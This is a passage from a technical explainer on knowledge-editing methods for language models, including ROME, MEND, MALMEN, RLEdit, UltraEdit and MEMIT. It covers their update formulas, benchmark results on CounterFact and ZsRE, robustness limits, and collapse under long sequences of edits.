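Both edits fully change the value for the edited subject, but ROME does so mainly through the rare direction, where few other keys lie. If $C$ is an average over ordinary text, the mean squared disturbance from the plain edit is $0.25 \times 9 + 0.25 \times 1 = 2.5$ times the squared length of $r$, while the disturbance from ROME is $0.01 \times 9 + 0.81 \times 1 = 0.9$ times.

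### What the covariance matrix protects

The example explains how ROME can make a large change for one subject without affecting most other text. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) tested this by removing $C$ from ROME and making a series of edits to LLaMA-2-7B. Without $C$, the model's scores on general benchmarks, including common sense and programming tests, fell considerably further than with it. The benefit of $C$ began to fade after about 20 edits. Because these benchmarks measure capability, the results support the explanation of ROME's locality only indirectly.

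In the same example, ROME offers little protection for a key in the rare direction, which receives $0.9r$, nearly twice as much as from the plain edit. $C$ describes Wikipedia text as a whole, so it does not specifically protect subjects similar to the edited one. If two bronze statues share features that are rare in other text, ROME may push the edit toward those features.

*Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such overlaps by searching about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia for unrelated passages whose keys had a high value of $k^\top C^{-1}k_*$ for subjects in CounterFact. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage ending in "Kobe", and the closest for the BMW Z3 was one ending in "The Toyota Celica". Editing a fact about Jordan is therefore likely to have some effect on what the model outputs about Kobe Bryant.

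$C$ also cannot protect the edited subject's other properties. The model computes the key at the end of the statue's name, before it processes the words that ask about the material, the height or the sculptor. So all these prompts produce roughly the same key and receive the whole of $r$. Only the KL term in the search for $v_*$ discourages unwanted changes to these properties, and it uses just one prompt. This probably contributes to ROME's low locality on KnowEdit.

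ROME's name might suggest that its results come from making a rank-one change, but ordinary training does that too. As *PropMEND* (2025) explains in describing MEND, the gradient for a weight matrix on one token is an error vector $\delta$ times the input vector. One step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\delta k^\top$$

This is also a rank-one change, and it lies along the plain key, so rank alone cannot explain why ROME outperforms fine-tuning. Unlike fine-tuning, ROME uses $C$, searches for a complete new value before it changes any weights, and acts only on the last token of the subject.

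The last of these differences may matter a great deal for locality. Fine-tuning on a whole prompt adds up one such product for every token, including the words "is made of", which ROME leaves out of the calculation. Prompts about other statues contain the same words and produce similar keys there, so fine-tuning can easily change the model's answers to them too.

### Results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

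Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other editors on 7,500 CounterFact records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J, using CounterFact's lenient rule for success. FT-L developed from constrained fine-tuning. Knowledge neurons, a method by Dai and colleagues, uses gradients to find a few neurons linked to a fact and changes the weights attached to them.

| Model | Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
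|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
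| GPT-J | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME was the only editor with both good generalization and good locality. Knowledge neurons hardly changed the model's answers. The other methods made the edits, but either failed to carry them over to reworded prompts or changed the answers for neighboring subjects.

Fine-tuning performed worst on GPT-J. It made every edit, but the false object became more probable than the correct one on almost 90% of neighborhood prompts. It also damaged the model's writing. After an edit that changed the musician Garth Knox's birthplace to Frankfurt, GPT-J generated text saying that Knox's parents were from "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt" and kept repeating the word.

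This failure may be due more to the settings than to fine-tuning in general. Meng and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0005, for both models, and varied only the layer when they searched for good settings for unconstrained fine-tuning. For constrained fine-tuning on GPT-J, they found that the best limit on each weight's movement was 0.00005. Adam's first step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so unconstrained fine-tuning probably moved weights by about ten times that limit in one step. This comparison is only rough because the two versions trained different layers.

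The methods also changed different layers, which complicates the comparison with ROME. On GPT-2 XL, ROME changed layer 18, fine-tuning changed layer 1, and constrained fine-tuning changed layer 0. Meng and colleagues chose the fine-tuning layers that worked best in a trial on 50 records. This is fair to each method, but we can't separate the effect of the layer from the effect of the method using the table. ROME also trained its value with random texts before the prompt and with the KL term, while fine-tuning used neither.

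Other tests by Meng and colleagues give more direct evidence about location. They ran ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalization peaked at layer 18. In a second test, they edited the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome by fine-tuning the attention weights at layer 33, where tracing had shown a strong attention effect. The edited model gave the new location when the prompt closely matched the edit, but its answer to "What is the Eiffel Tower?" still described the tower as a symbol of France. With ROME, the answer described it as "the symbol of Rome". The second test is weaker evidence because it changed the method as well as the location.

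ROME's advantage was smaller on ZsRE, where it scored 88.1% on generalization, compared with 82.1% for fine-tuning and 99.3% for a version of MEND trained on ZsRE. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts for 50 edits, and were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from constrained fine-tuning. But they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a weakness that did not show up in the automatic scores.

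### When the subject's wording or position changes

ROME adds a correction to the old matrix without removing the old value. If a new prompt produces a key that differs from $k_*$, the layer returns the old value plus only a fraction of $r$. When the fraction is small, the model is likely to give its old answer.

Yan and colleagues tested ROME on LLaMA-2-7B, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable one. ROME succeeded on 100% of the original CounterFact prompts. Success fell to 89.8% when they added a long unrelated passage, to 61.0% when they reworded the subject (for example, "Republic of Slovenia" instead of "Slovenia"), and to 13.0% when they shuffled the tokens of the subject's name. The last test is artificial, since a shuffled name may no longer identify anything.

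Rewording or shuffling the subject generally reduced the key's similarity to the original to below 0.4, on a scale where the original key scores 1, and sometimes to the level of a random key. CounterFact's own rewordings keep the subject's name intact, so the high generalization scores in the original results do not measure this problem. Even on ordinary rewordings that keep the name, ROME succeeded only 63.8% of the time under Yan's stricter rule.

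To fix this, Yan and colleagues added a small trained module, the Robust Edit Pathway, which moves the keys of a reworded subject closer to $k_*$. A gate turns it on only for tokens that seem to belong to the edited subject. The module raised ROME's success from 61.0% to 88.0% on subject wordings used to train it, and from 62.6% to 75.5% on new ones. Locality fell slightly, from 96.1% to 94.6%. The module also makes ROME less simple, because it needs its own training and stays attached to the model.

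The depth of the edited layer also affects how stable the key is. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) compared the subject's keys in original and reworded prompts at layers 5 to 25. In higher layers, the keys were less similar and ROME generalized less well. The keys probably differ more there because attention has had more chances to mix the surrounding words into the subject's position. This suggests a reason to avoid late layers regardless of where the model stores facts, since ROME needs the same subject to reliably produce the same key.

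ROME also requires identifying which words are the subject. When *Everything is Editable* (2024) used the last token of the question instead of the last token of the subject, ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1% on the original questions and from 68.4% to 23.6% on reworded ones. The subject is easy to find for a fact such as the statue's material, but a paragraph of free text may not have a single subject.

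Text before the prompt can bring back the old answer as well. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, tested this with MEMIT, which uses the same kind of key as ROME. One of their examples changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, then puts a question about the iPhone before the prompt. Across their test edits, adding sentences that contained a word closely tied to the old answer cut edit success from 90.9% to 69.1%. In the Tim Cook example, "iPhone" received the most attention and the model could have recovered "Apple" directly from it, so a changed key may not be the main cause of the drop.

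Park and colleagues' remedy, CoRE, changes how the editor finds the new value. During this search, ROME and MEMIT put random or generic text that has little to do with the fact before the prompt. CoRE instead uses text containing the subject, the old object and the new object, and penalizes differences between the hidden states these texts produce. This considerably reduced the performance lost to distracting text.

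Some limits would remain even if the key were perfectly stable. An edit works only from subject to object. After ROME edits a model to place the Space Needle in another city, the model can still answer "the Space Needle" when asked for Seattle's most famous landmark, because that prompt does not contain the edited subject. Meng and colleagues say that changing both directions takes two edits. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested reversed statements and synonyms on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, and ROME scored much lower on both than on the edit's own prompt.

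Repeated edits to one subject also interfere with each other. They share almost the same key, and the layer can return only one value for it, so a second edit to the statue tends to replace the value stored for the first. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the first edit in a series survived much less well when the last edit was to the same subject than when it was to a different one. With many edits to different subjects, the original ROME code can make a model collapse. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that this happens partly because the code used an averaged key in one part of the formula and an unaveraged key in another.

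## MEND: learning how to change the weights

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) takes the gradient that fine-tuning would use and passes it through a trained hypernetwork before changing the model. Unlike ROME, it has no step for finding where the model stores a fact. Its high locality on KnowEdit most likely comes from its training, which penalizes the hypernetwork for changing unrelated answers.

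### Splitting the gradient into two vectors

Write $k_j$ for the key at token $j$ and $\delta_j$ for the error vector, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the value that the matrix returns. Each token contributes one rank-one product, so the gradient for a whole prompt and answer is the sum

$$G = \sum_j \delta_j k_j^\top$$

Fine-tuning subtracts a multiple of $G$ from the matrix. MEND instead feeds each pair of vectors to a hypernetwork $g$, which returns an altered pair, and builds the weight change from those:

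$$(\tilde k_j, \tilde\delta_j) = g(k_j, \delta_j), \qquad \Delta W = -\alpha \sum_j \tilde\delta_j \tilde k_j^\top$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size, which MEND also learns.

The two altered vectors have different jobs. For some other key $k$, the term for token $j$ changes the value by

$$-\alpha\,\tilde\delta_j\,(\tilde k_j^\top k)$$

$\tilde\delta_j$ sets the direction in which values move, and $\tilde k_j$ determines which prompts the edit affects. If the hypernetwork makes $\tilde k_j$ nearly perpendicular to the keys of unrelated prompts, the edit hardly changes their values. The hypernetwork can also shrink the terms for shared words such as "is made of". ROME similarly replaces the key $k_*$ with $C^{-1}k_*$, but it calculates the replacement from Wikipedia statistics, while MEND learns its replacement from examples.

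Working with two vectors also keeps the hypernetwork to a manageable size. In GPT-2 XL, $W_{proj}$ has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, or about 10 million. A linear layer that mapped a full gradient to a full weight change would need about 10 million squared, or 100 trillion, parameters. The key and error vector together have 8,000 entries, so a linear layer mapping one such pair to another needs 64 million. MEND reduces this further by writing the layer as a product of two thin matrices. With an inner dimension of 1,000, they would have 16 million parameters. Matrices of the same shape can share one hypernetwork, with a learned scale and offset for each layer, as *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) explains.

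KnowledgeEditor, the earlier hypernetwork method, kept its hypernetwork small differently, by turning the text of the edit into rank-one masks and applying them to the gradient. "Fast Model Editing at Scale", the paper that introduced MEND, reports that MEND's hypernetwork can be trained in less than a day on one GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

### What the hypernetwork trains on

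Each training step makes an edit and then tests it:

1. The language model computes the gradient for a new answer, such as "limestone" for the statue.
2. The hypernetwork turns the gradient into a weight change, which produces an edited model.
3. The edited model answers a reworded version of the prompt and an unrelated prompt.
4. The errors on those two prompts update the hypernetwork. The language model goes back to its original weights.

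The loss has one term for each prompt. In the form used by Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning*, it is

$$L = -\log p_{\theta_e}(y_e \mid x'_e) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big)$$

where $\theta$ and $\theta_e$ are the original and edited weights, $x'_e$ is the reworded prompt, $y_e$ is the new answer and $x_{loc}$ is the unrelated prompt. The first term is large if the edited model does not say "limestone" when asked in other words. The second is large if its predictions on the unrelated prompt have moved away from the original model's. The number $\lambda$ sets how much locality counts. When Tan and colleagues re-ran MEND, they lowered it from 10 to 1, so the usual setting puts considerable weight on leaving other answers alone.

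These two terms closely match the tests for generalization and locality that researchers later apply, so MEND has trained on both kinds of prompt before it is evaluated. FT-L and FT-M train on neither kind, and ROME's KL term covers only one prompt, about the edited subject.

MEND has a similar benefit for generalization. On BERT-base, a small language model, Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning left a larger gap between edit success and generalization than MEND or their own hypernetwork method did.

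### Is the training objective enough?

The original MEND paper compared MEND with plain fine-tuning and with fine-tuning that adds a KL penalty for changing other predictions. On GPT-Neo and GPT-J, the penalty reduced the damage from fine-tuning, but fewer edits succeeded. MEND made more successful edits than either version. A penalty for side effects is therefore not enough to produce MEND's results. The hypernetwork also seems to benefit from learning in advance, from many examples, how to make an edit while preserving other predictions.

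The paper's ablations changed the hypernetwork's design but not its loss. On a small version of GPT-2, most edits failed when the hypernetwork received unnormalized inputs, or when it started from random weights instead of a state in which it returns the gradient unchanged. Giving it only the key or only the error vector increased the damage to other predictions. These results show that learning a good change is difficult and that both vectors matter, but they don't isolate the locality term. Training the same hypernetwork with $\lambda = 0$ would test that term's effect more directly.

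The cross-dataset experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer, because it changes the hypernetwork's training data but keeps the same editor. They trained MEND on one dataset, then used it to make edits from another. The table compares the results with MEND's ordinary scores, all in percent. Edit success again includes reworded prompts.

| Edits from | Hypernetwork trained on | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
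|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData-recent | WikiData-recent | 95.75 | 55.88 | 94.76 |
| WikiData-recent | ZsRE | 95.91 | 61.80 | 66.57 |
| ZsRE | ZsRE | 96.74 | 60.41 | 92.79 |
| ZsRE | WikiData-recent | 89.79 | 54.36 | 95.80 |
| WikiData-counterfact | Facts about random subjects | 80.03 | 52.01 | 94.38 |
| WikiData-counterfact | WikiData-recent | 66.15 | 45.95 | 94.83 |

When the hypernetwork was trained on ZsRE, its locality on WikiData-recent fell by 28 points, although it made just as many edits. Its lead over FT-M on that dataset shrank from 30 points to about two. The language model and the edited layers were the same, so most of MEND's advantage there must have come from its training data. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that MEND finds the neurons holding a fact. If it had learned where Llama 2 stores facts in general, that should have helped on both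 datasets.

But in the other two transfers, locality rose slightly, to 95.80% on ZsRE and 94.83% on WikiData-counterfact, while edit success fell by 7 points on ZsRE and 14 on WikiData-counterfact. Failed edits partly explain the high locality, since an edit that fails is less likely to disturb anything else. Still, edit success on ZsRE was almost 90%, so failed edits can't account for most of the 95.80%. A hypernetwork can evidently learn to avoid some side effects, even when it edits new facts.

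Zhang and colleagues concluded that the hypernetwork trained on ZsRE transferred better, and credited the dataset's enormous size. That conclusion fits the hypernetwork's scores for edit success and portability, but it did worst on locality, possibly because of the locality prompts. The original ZsRE dataset uses questions about unrelated subjects, so training with them would not teach a hypernetwork to preserve the edited subject's other properties, which WikiData-recent tests. If that is right, using the same training set with different locality prompts should recover much of the lost locality.

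*PropMEND* is further evidence that a learned editor does best on edits like those it was trained on. It trains a MEND-style hypernetwork so that the edited model can also answer questions about the consequences of a new fact. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the hypernetwork scored 76.7 out of 100 on portability when the test resembled the training data, but only 35.2 with new entities, 34.5 with new relations and 18.3 when both were new. Putting the fact in front of the question scored 41.5, 29.4 and 31.7 in those last three cases, beating the hypernetwork except when only the relations were new. Locality also fell, from 95.5 when the test resembled the training data to 77.5 when entities and relations were both new, while the unedited model's score on the same questions fell only from 94.7 to 90.7.

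Training on the right dataset doesn't guarantee good locality, though. MEND's locality score is very low even after training on CounterFact. Its training loss includes an unrelated prompt, which does little to prepare it for neighborhood prompts.

### Why many edits cause trouble

MEND is designed to make one or a few edits to a model whose weights are the same as when MEND was trained. Making many edits breaks these conditions in two ways.

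When a user makes many edits at once, MEND computes a weight change for each token of each edit and adds them all up. The changes can interfere with each other. Suppose that two edits have the keys $k_1 = (1,\ 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.8,\ 0.6)$, and that the first should move its value by $r$ and the second by $-r$. On its own, each edit could use the rank-one change $r k_1^\top$ or $-r k_2^\top$. Their sum, however, changes the first value by

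$$r\,(k_1^\top k_1 - k_2^\top k_1) = r\,(1 - 0.8) = 0.2r$$

and the second by $-0.2r$. The two keys are so similar that each edit cancels four-fifths of the other. In scaling curves reproduced in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, MEND performed well up to about ten edits but lost nearly all its edit success before reaching batches of 1,000. Some published comparisons make this look worse than it needs to, because they use a hypernetwork trained for single edits.

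In sequential editing, each edit changes the model that produces the next gradient. The hypernetwork was trained on gradients from the original model, so it may produce poor weight changes for the edited one. Its loss also covers only the current edit, so nothing in training discourages it from undoing earlier ones.

### MALMEN, RLEdit and UltraEdit

Three later editors start from the same key and error vectors. Tan and colleagues designed MALMEN for large batches of edits. Li, Jiang and colleagues designed RLEdit for long sequences in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025). Gu, Huang and colleagues' UltraEdit, from *UltraEdit* (2025), is also for long sequences but has no hypernetwork.

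| Editor | What alters the gradient | How it combines edits in a batch | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | Hypernetwork | Adds the changes | Single edits or small batches |
| MALMEN | Hypernetwork with MEND's architecture | Regularized least squares | Large batches |
| RLEdit | Hypernetwork | Regularized least squares | Whole sequences of edits |
| UltraEdit | Fixed formula with running averages | Regularized least squares | None |

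**MALMEN** still trains a hypernetwork, but it changes what happens to the output. For each token, it works out how far the hypernetwork's proposed change would move that token's value, and calls the result $d_j$. It then looks for one weight change that comes as close as possible to moving every value by the right amount:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \|\Delta W K - D\|^2 + \lambda_r \|\Delta W\|^2, \qquad \Delta W = D K^\top (K K^\top + \lambda_r I)^{-1}$$

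The columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $D$ are the vectors $d_j$. MALMEN learns the number $\lambda_r$, which limits the size of the change. In the example with two edits, setting $\lambda_r$ to zero gives $\Delta W = r\,(1,\ -3)$, which moves the first value by exactly $r$ and the second by exactly $-r$. But the weight change is larger and could do more damage elsewhere, which is one reason to keep $\lambda_r$ above zero. Another is that the matrix $KK^\top$ has no inverse when there are fewer keys than entries in a key. Without the penalty, edit success was zero after 512 edits to GPT-2.

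Tan and colleagues tested the least-squares rule by switching back to addition. For 512 edits to GPT-2, edit success was 52.2% with addition and 99.7% with least squares, while locality was nearly the same. Least squares also made the gap between the intended and actual change for each edit about a thousand times smaller on GPT-2. On BERT-base, it raised edit success from 79.1% to 93.0% and locality from 72.9% to 89.5%. Because the hypernetwork's architecture stayed the same, these results are good evidence that addition caused much of MEND's trouble with batches.

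MALMEN also saves memory. MEND's training has to store all of the hypernetwork's intermediate results while it sends the error back through both networks. MALMEN first computes the gradient of the error with respect to the edited weights, which takes up the same amount of memory for any number of edits. It then sends this gradient back through the hypernetwork in small batches, with mathematically identical results. On GPT-J, MALMEN could edit over a hundred times as many facts as MEND with similar performance, even though Tan's team had trained this version of MEND on simultaneous edits. But MALMEN still learns from one fixed model, so it has the same difficulty with sequential editing as MEND.

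**RLEdit** keeps the hypernetwork and changes its training. The model no longer returns to its original weights after each practice edit. The hypernetwork edits it again and again, and so learns from gradients of models that already contain its own edits. At step $t$ the loss is

$$L_t = \sum_{i=t-q}^{t} \mu^{\,t-i}\big(L_{e,i} + \lambda L_{loc,i}\big) + \beta\,\|\Delta W_t\|^2$$

where $L_{e,i}$ and $L_{loc,i}$ are MEND's two terms for edit $i$. The sum includes the previous $q$ edits, with less weight on older ones because $\mu$ is below 1, so the hypernetwork pays a price for making the model forget them. The locality terms always compare the model with its original version, which penalizes damage that builds up slowly. The last term discourages large changes. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the weight change as the action and the negative loss as the reward.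 In practice their algorithm adds up the losses over the whole sequence and trains the hypernetwork on the total by ordinary back-propagation.

After 8,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, made in 400 batches of 20, MEND scored zero on edit success, generalization and locality. Edit success was 9.87% for MALMEN and 89.42% for RLEdit. RLEdit's locality was 44.78%.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure of older hypernetworks mainly to training on the model's original weights, which earlier edits have since changed. Their results suggest that this is only part of the cause. When they retrained the hypernetworks for each new edit, MEND still scored zero and MALMEN's edit success rose only to 12.23%. Retraining fits a hypernetwork to the current weights, but its loss still does not account for earlier edits or accumulated damage. MALMEN also sometimes worked without retraining, reaching 94.56% edit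 success with Gemma 2 9B on FEVER, a dataset of claims to mark as true or false.

When Li's team added RLEdit's training to the older editors and made 2,000 edits, MEND's scores improved by 22.89% on average and MALMEN's by 51.86%. MEND may have gained less because it still added up the changes within each batch of 100.

**UltraEdit** removes the hypernetwork and all its training. For each edit, it records the key $k_i$ and error vector $\delta_i$ at the position of the answer, so it doesn't need to know which words are the subject. It then rescales every entry using a mean and standard deviation that it updates throughout the sequence:

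$$\hat z_i = \frac{z_i - \mu_z}{\sigma_z + \varepsilon}, \qquad z_i = (k_i,\ \delta_i)$$

Splitting $\hat z_i$ back into its two parts gives $\hat k_i$ and $\hat\delta_i$. UltraEdit sets the desired change to the value at

$$d_i = -\eta\,\|\hat k_i\|^2\,\hat\delta_i$$

and combines the edits with MALMEN's formula, fixing $\lambda_r$ at 1. The rescaling replaces the learned part of the editor.

Gu and colleagues argue that rescaling also serves the same purpose as ROME's covariance matrix $C$, because it makes the keys' covariance close to the identity matrix. This can be only roughly true, since rescaling entries one at a time evens out their sizes but does not remove the correlations between them, which $C$ also records. Their formula for the weight change also uses the original keys, not the rescaled ones.

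Whatever the reason, the rescaling raised edit success from 36.15% to 84.47% in tests of 20,000 ZsRE edits, averaged over three models. When Gu's team kept the rescaling but stopped updating the averages, edit success fell to 1.11% and locality to 0.07%. Rescaling with outdated averages was far worse than no rescaling, which shows how much the keys and gradients shift as edits accumulate.

*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) connects UltraEdit with RLEdit through a theoretical analysis of why running normalization keeps a model stable over long sequences of edits. The results also hold if the rescaled gradients first pass through a shallow hypernetwork like RLEdit's. In this analysis, the normalization and the regularized least squares keep the model stable, and the hypernetwork only refines the direction of each edit.

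The scores are consistent with this. After 20,000 ZsRE edits to the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues measured 91.34% edit success and 41.94% locality for RLEdit, compared with 90.07% and 49.51% for UltraEdit. On Mistral 7B, UltraEdit led by about 13 points on edit success and 24 on locality. In long sequences of edits, an editor can therefore match or beat a trained hypernetwork on locality without being trained for it. These tests don't show whether it could also match MEND's locality on a single edit, where the hypernetwork works under the conditions it was trained for.

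## MEMIT and AlphaEdit: making many edits without damage

MEMIT and AlphaEdit extend ROME's least-squares method to thousands of edits. MEMIT balances storing new values against disturbing old ones, while AlphaEdit restricts each edit to directions in which ordinary keys have little component. Both can edit the same matrices in the same layers, so comparing them shows how much the rule for preserving old values matters. The rule makes very little difference for a single edit, but it can determine whether the model still works after thousands of edits in sequence.

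### MEMIT's update for a batch

ROME requires the edited matrix to return one new value exactly. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced that requirement with a penalty, which allows many edits at once. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of all the edits in a batch, and the columns of $V_1$ their new values. The changes the batch should make to the old values are $R = V_1 - WK_1$. MEMIT looks for the weight change $\Delta$ that minimizes

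$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta k\|^2 + \|\Delta K_1 - R\|^2$$

The first term measures how much the edits change the value of a key $k$ from ordinary text, on average, and the second measures how far the edits fall short of their new values. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to preservation. As in ROME, the derivation assumes that the original matrix already fits the old keys and values as well as possible.

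Let $C$ be the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, which is ROME's covariance matrix up to a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda \Delta C + (\Delta K_1 - R)K_1^\top = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = R K_1^\top\,(\lambda C + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

A typical value of $\lambda$ is 15,000. MEMIT accounts for interference between the keys in a batch through the matrix $K_1K_1^\top$, which measures how they overlap. MALMEN's formula has the same form with $\lambda_r I$ in place of $\lambda C$, so it penalizes large weight changes instead of disturbance to ordinary text.

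### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent first finds a hidden state $z$ at the last of these layers, at the end of the subject's name, that makes the model give the new answer. MEMIT then works upward from layer 3. If $h$ is the current hidden state at the last layer $L = 8$, layer $l$ has to add

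$$\frac{z - h}{L - l + 1}$$

MEMIT therefore assigns a sixth of the gap to layer 3, a fifth of what remains to layer 4, and so on, with layer 8 taking whatever is left. It recomputes the keys and hidden states after editing each layer because changing one layer alters the input to the next. If every layer made its assigned change exactly, each would contribute a sixth of the total. The penalty grows with the square of the change, so if the layers are otherwise alike, the six equal changes together add up to only a sixth of the penalty for making the whole change in one layer.

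The table shows the results of 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. The fine-tuning baseline used weight decay to limit forgetting.

| Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

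MEMIT was the only editor that both made the edits and left the model able to write normally. MEND hardly changed the model. ROME's scores are all close to 50%, which is what guessing would score on a test that only compares the probabilities of two answers.

This comparison puts ROME at a disadvantage, however, because Meng and colleagues ran it one edit at a time, while MEMIT made all 10,000 edits in a single update. ROME's code also contained a bug that matters most in long sequences of edits. ROME worked well with up to about ten edits, and for small numbers of edits it generalized slightly better than MEMIT.

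### ROME and MEMIT share an objective

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, point out that ROME and MEMIT both minimize the disturbance to old values while storing new ones. ROME imposes the new value as a strict condition, and MEMIT only penalizes missing it. Their own editor, EMMET, extends ROME's strict condition to a whole batch:

$$\Delta = R\,(K_1^\top C^{-1}K_1)^{-1}K_1^\top C^{-1}$$

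With a single key, this is ROME's formula. MEMIT's update can be rearranged into nearly the same form:

$$\Delta = R\,(K_1^\top C^{-1}K_1 + \lambda I)^{-1}K_1^\top C^{-1}$$

The only difference is the term $\lambda I$. For one edit to one layer, the relation is even simpler:

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = \frac{s}{\lambda + s}\,\Delta_{\text{ROME}}, \qquad s = k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$$

MEMIT's change is thus a scaled-down version of ROME's. In the earlier example, where $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and the edited key is (1, 1), $s$ is 10/9. MEMIT's change is then 53% as large as ROME's with $\lambda = 1$, and 99% as large with $\lambda = 0.01$.

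Experiments agree with the algebra. Gupta's team compared MEMIT with a corrected version of ROME, limiting both to the same single layer and making 1,000 separate CounterFact edits. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two methods' scores for edit success, generalization and locality differed by at most 0.2 points. On Llama 2 7B, MEMIT generalized less well than ROME (91.7% against 96.7%) but had better locality (82.8% against 80.8%), as one would expect from a smaller change in the same direction.

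The same experiments help separate the effect of MEMIT's formula from the effect of editing several layers. When it edited only one layer, MEMIT could handle batches of up to 1,024 edits on GPT-2 XL, 256 on Llama 2 and 4,096 on GPT-J. For larger batches, spreading the change over several layers improved the results, except on Llama 2.

Gupta and colleagues had hoped that EMMET's strict condition would do less damage than MEMIT's penalty, but the two editors performed almost identically on batches of up to 10,000 edits and degraded the model similarly on general language tasks. The matrix that EMMET inverts was numerically unstable, so the researchers added 0.1 times the identity matrix to it. That turns EMMET's formula into MEMIT's with a different weight on preservation, which is why EMMET needed a larger preservation weight to reach the same peak scores. The results are therefore similar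 largely because the two formulas differ only in that weight, and we can learn little from them about whether a truly strict condition would be better or worse.

### How a sequence of edits breaks a model

A batch update takes account of every key in the batch. In sequential editing, the earlier edits are already in the weights, and neither ROME nor the original MEMIT formula includes their keys. Suppose that ROME has stored a new value for a key $k_1$. A later edit with key $k_2$ and change $r_2$ moves that stored value by

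$$r_2\,\frac{k_1^\top C^{-1}k_2}{k_2^\top C^{-1}k_2}$$

If the fraction is 0.1, one later edit does little harm. But suppose a hundred later edits each overlap with $k_1$ by that much, and their changes have similar lengths and unrelated directions. Together they move the stored value by about $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ times the length of a typical edit, which leaves it about as far from its target as it was before the edit. Later edits damage unedited facts in the same way. Every edit also adds another matrix to the weights, so the total change tends to keep growing.

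Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tracked this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They drew four samples of 1,000 CounterFact edits and applied each sample one edit at a time. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but locality fell steadily and the model slowly forgot earlier edits. Its scores on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, also declined. Since no two edits in a sample shared a subject, the forgetting must have come from interference, not from edits contradicting each other.

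Then the model suddenly failed, after anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the sample. New edits stopped working, almost all the earlier ones were lost, and the model could no longer do the language tasks. Gupta and colleagues traced each failure to a single edit, which they called a disabling edit. On average, disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

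Fine-tuning with a limit on the weight change forgot earlier edits much faster than ROME did before its collapse, but it did not collapse suddenly. MEND could not make a sequence of edits.

### Single ROME edits that cause collapse

Disabling edits turned out to be mainly a fault in ROME's code. ROME's formula uses the key $k_*$, averaged over several random texts placed before the subject. In some places the code used $k_p$ instead, the key from the prompt with no text before it:

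$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_p)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_p}$$

In the correct formula, the denominator is $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$, which is always positive. If a different key replaces one of the two $k_*$ terms, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the weight change enormous.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured this on CounterFact edits already known to cause collapse. On GPT-2 XL, the average size of the denominator was 0.04 for these edits and 9.60 for normal ones. One such edit could raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, from about 69 to more than 26,000. When Yang's team used the averaged key throughout, perplexity after the same edits stayed below 71.

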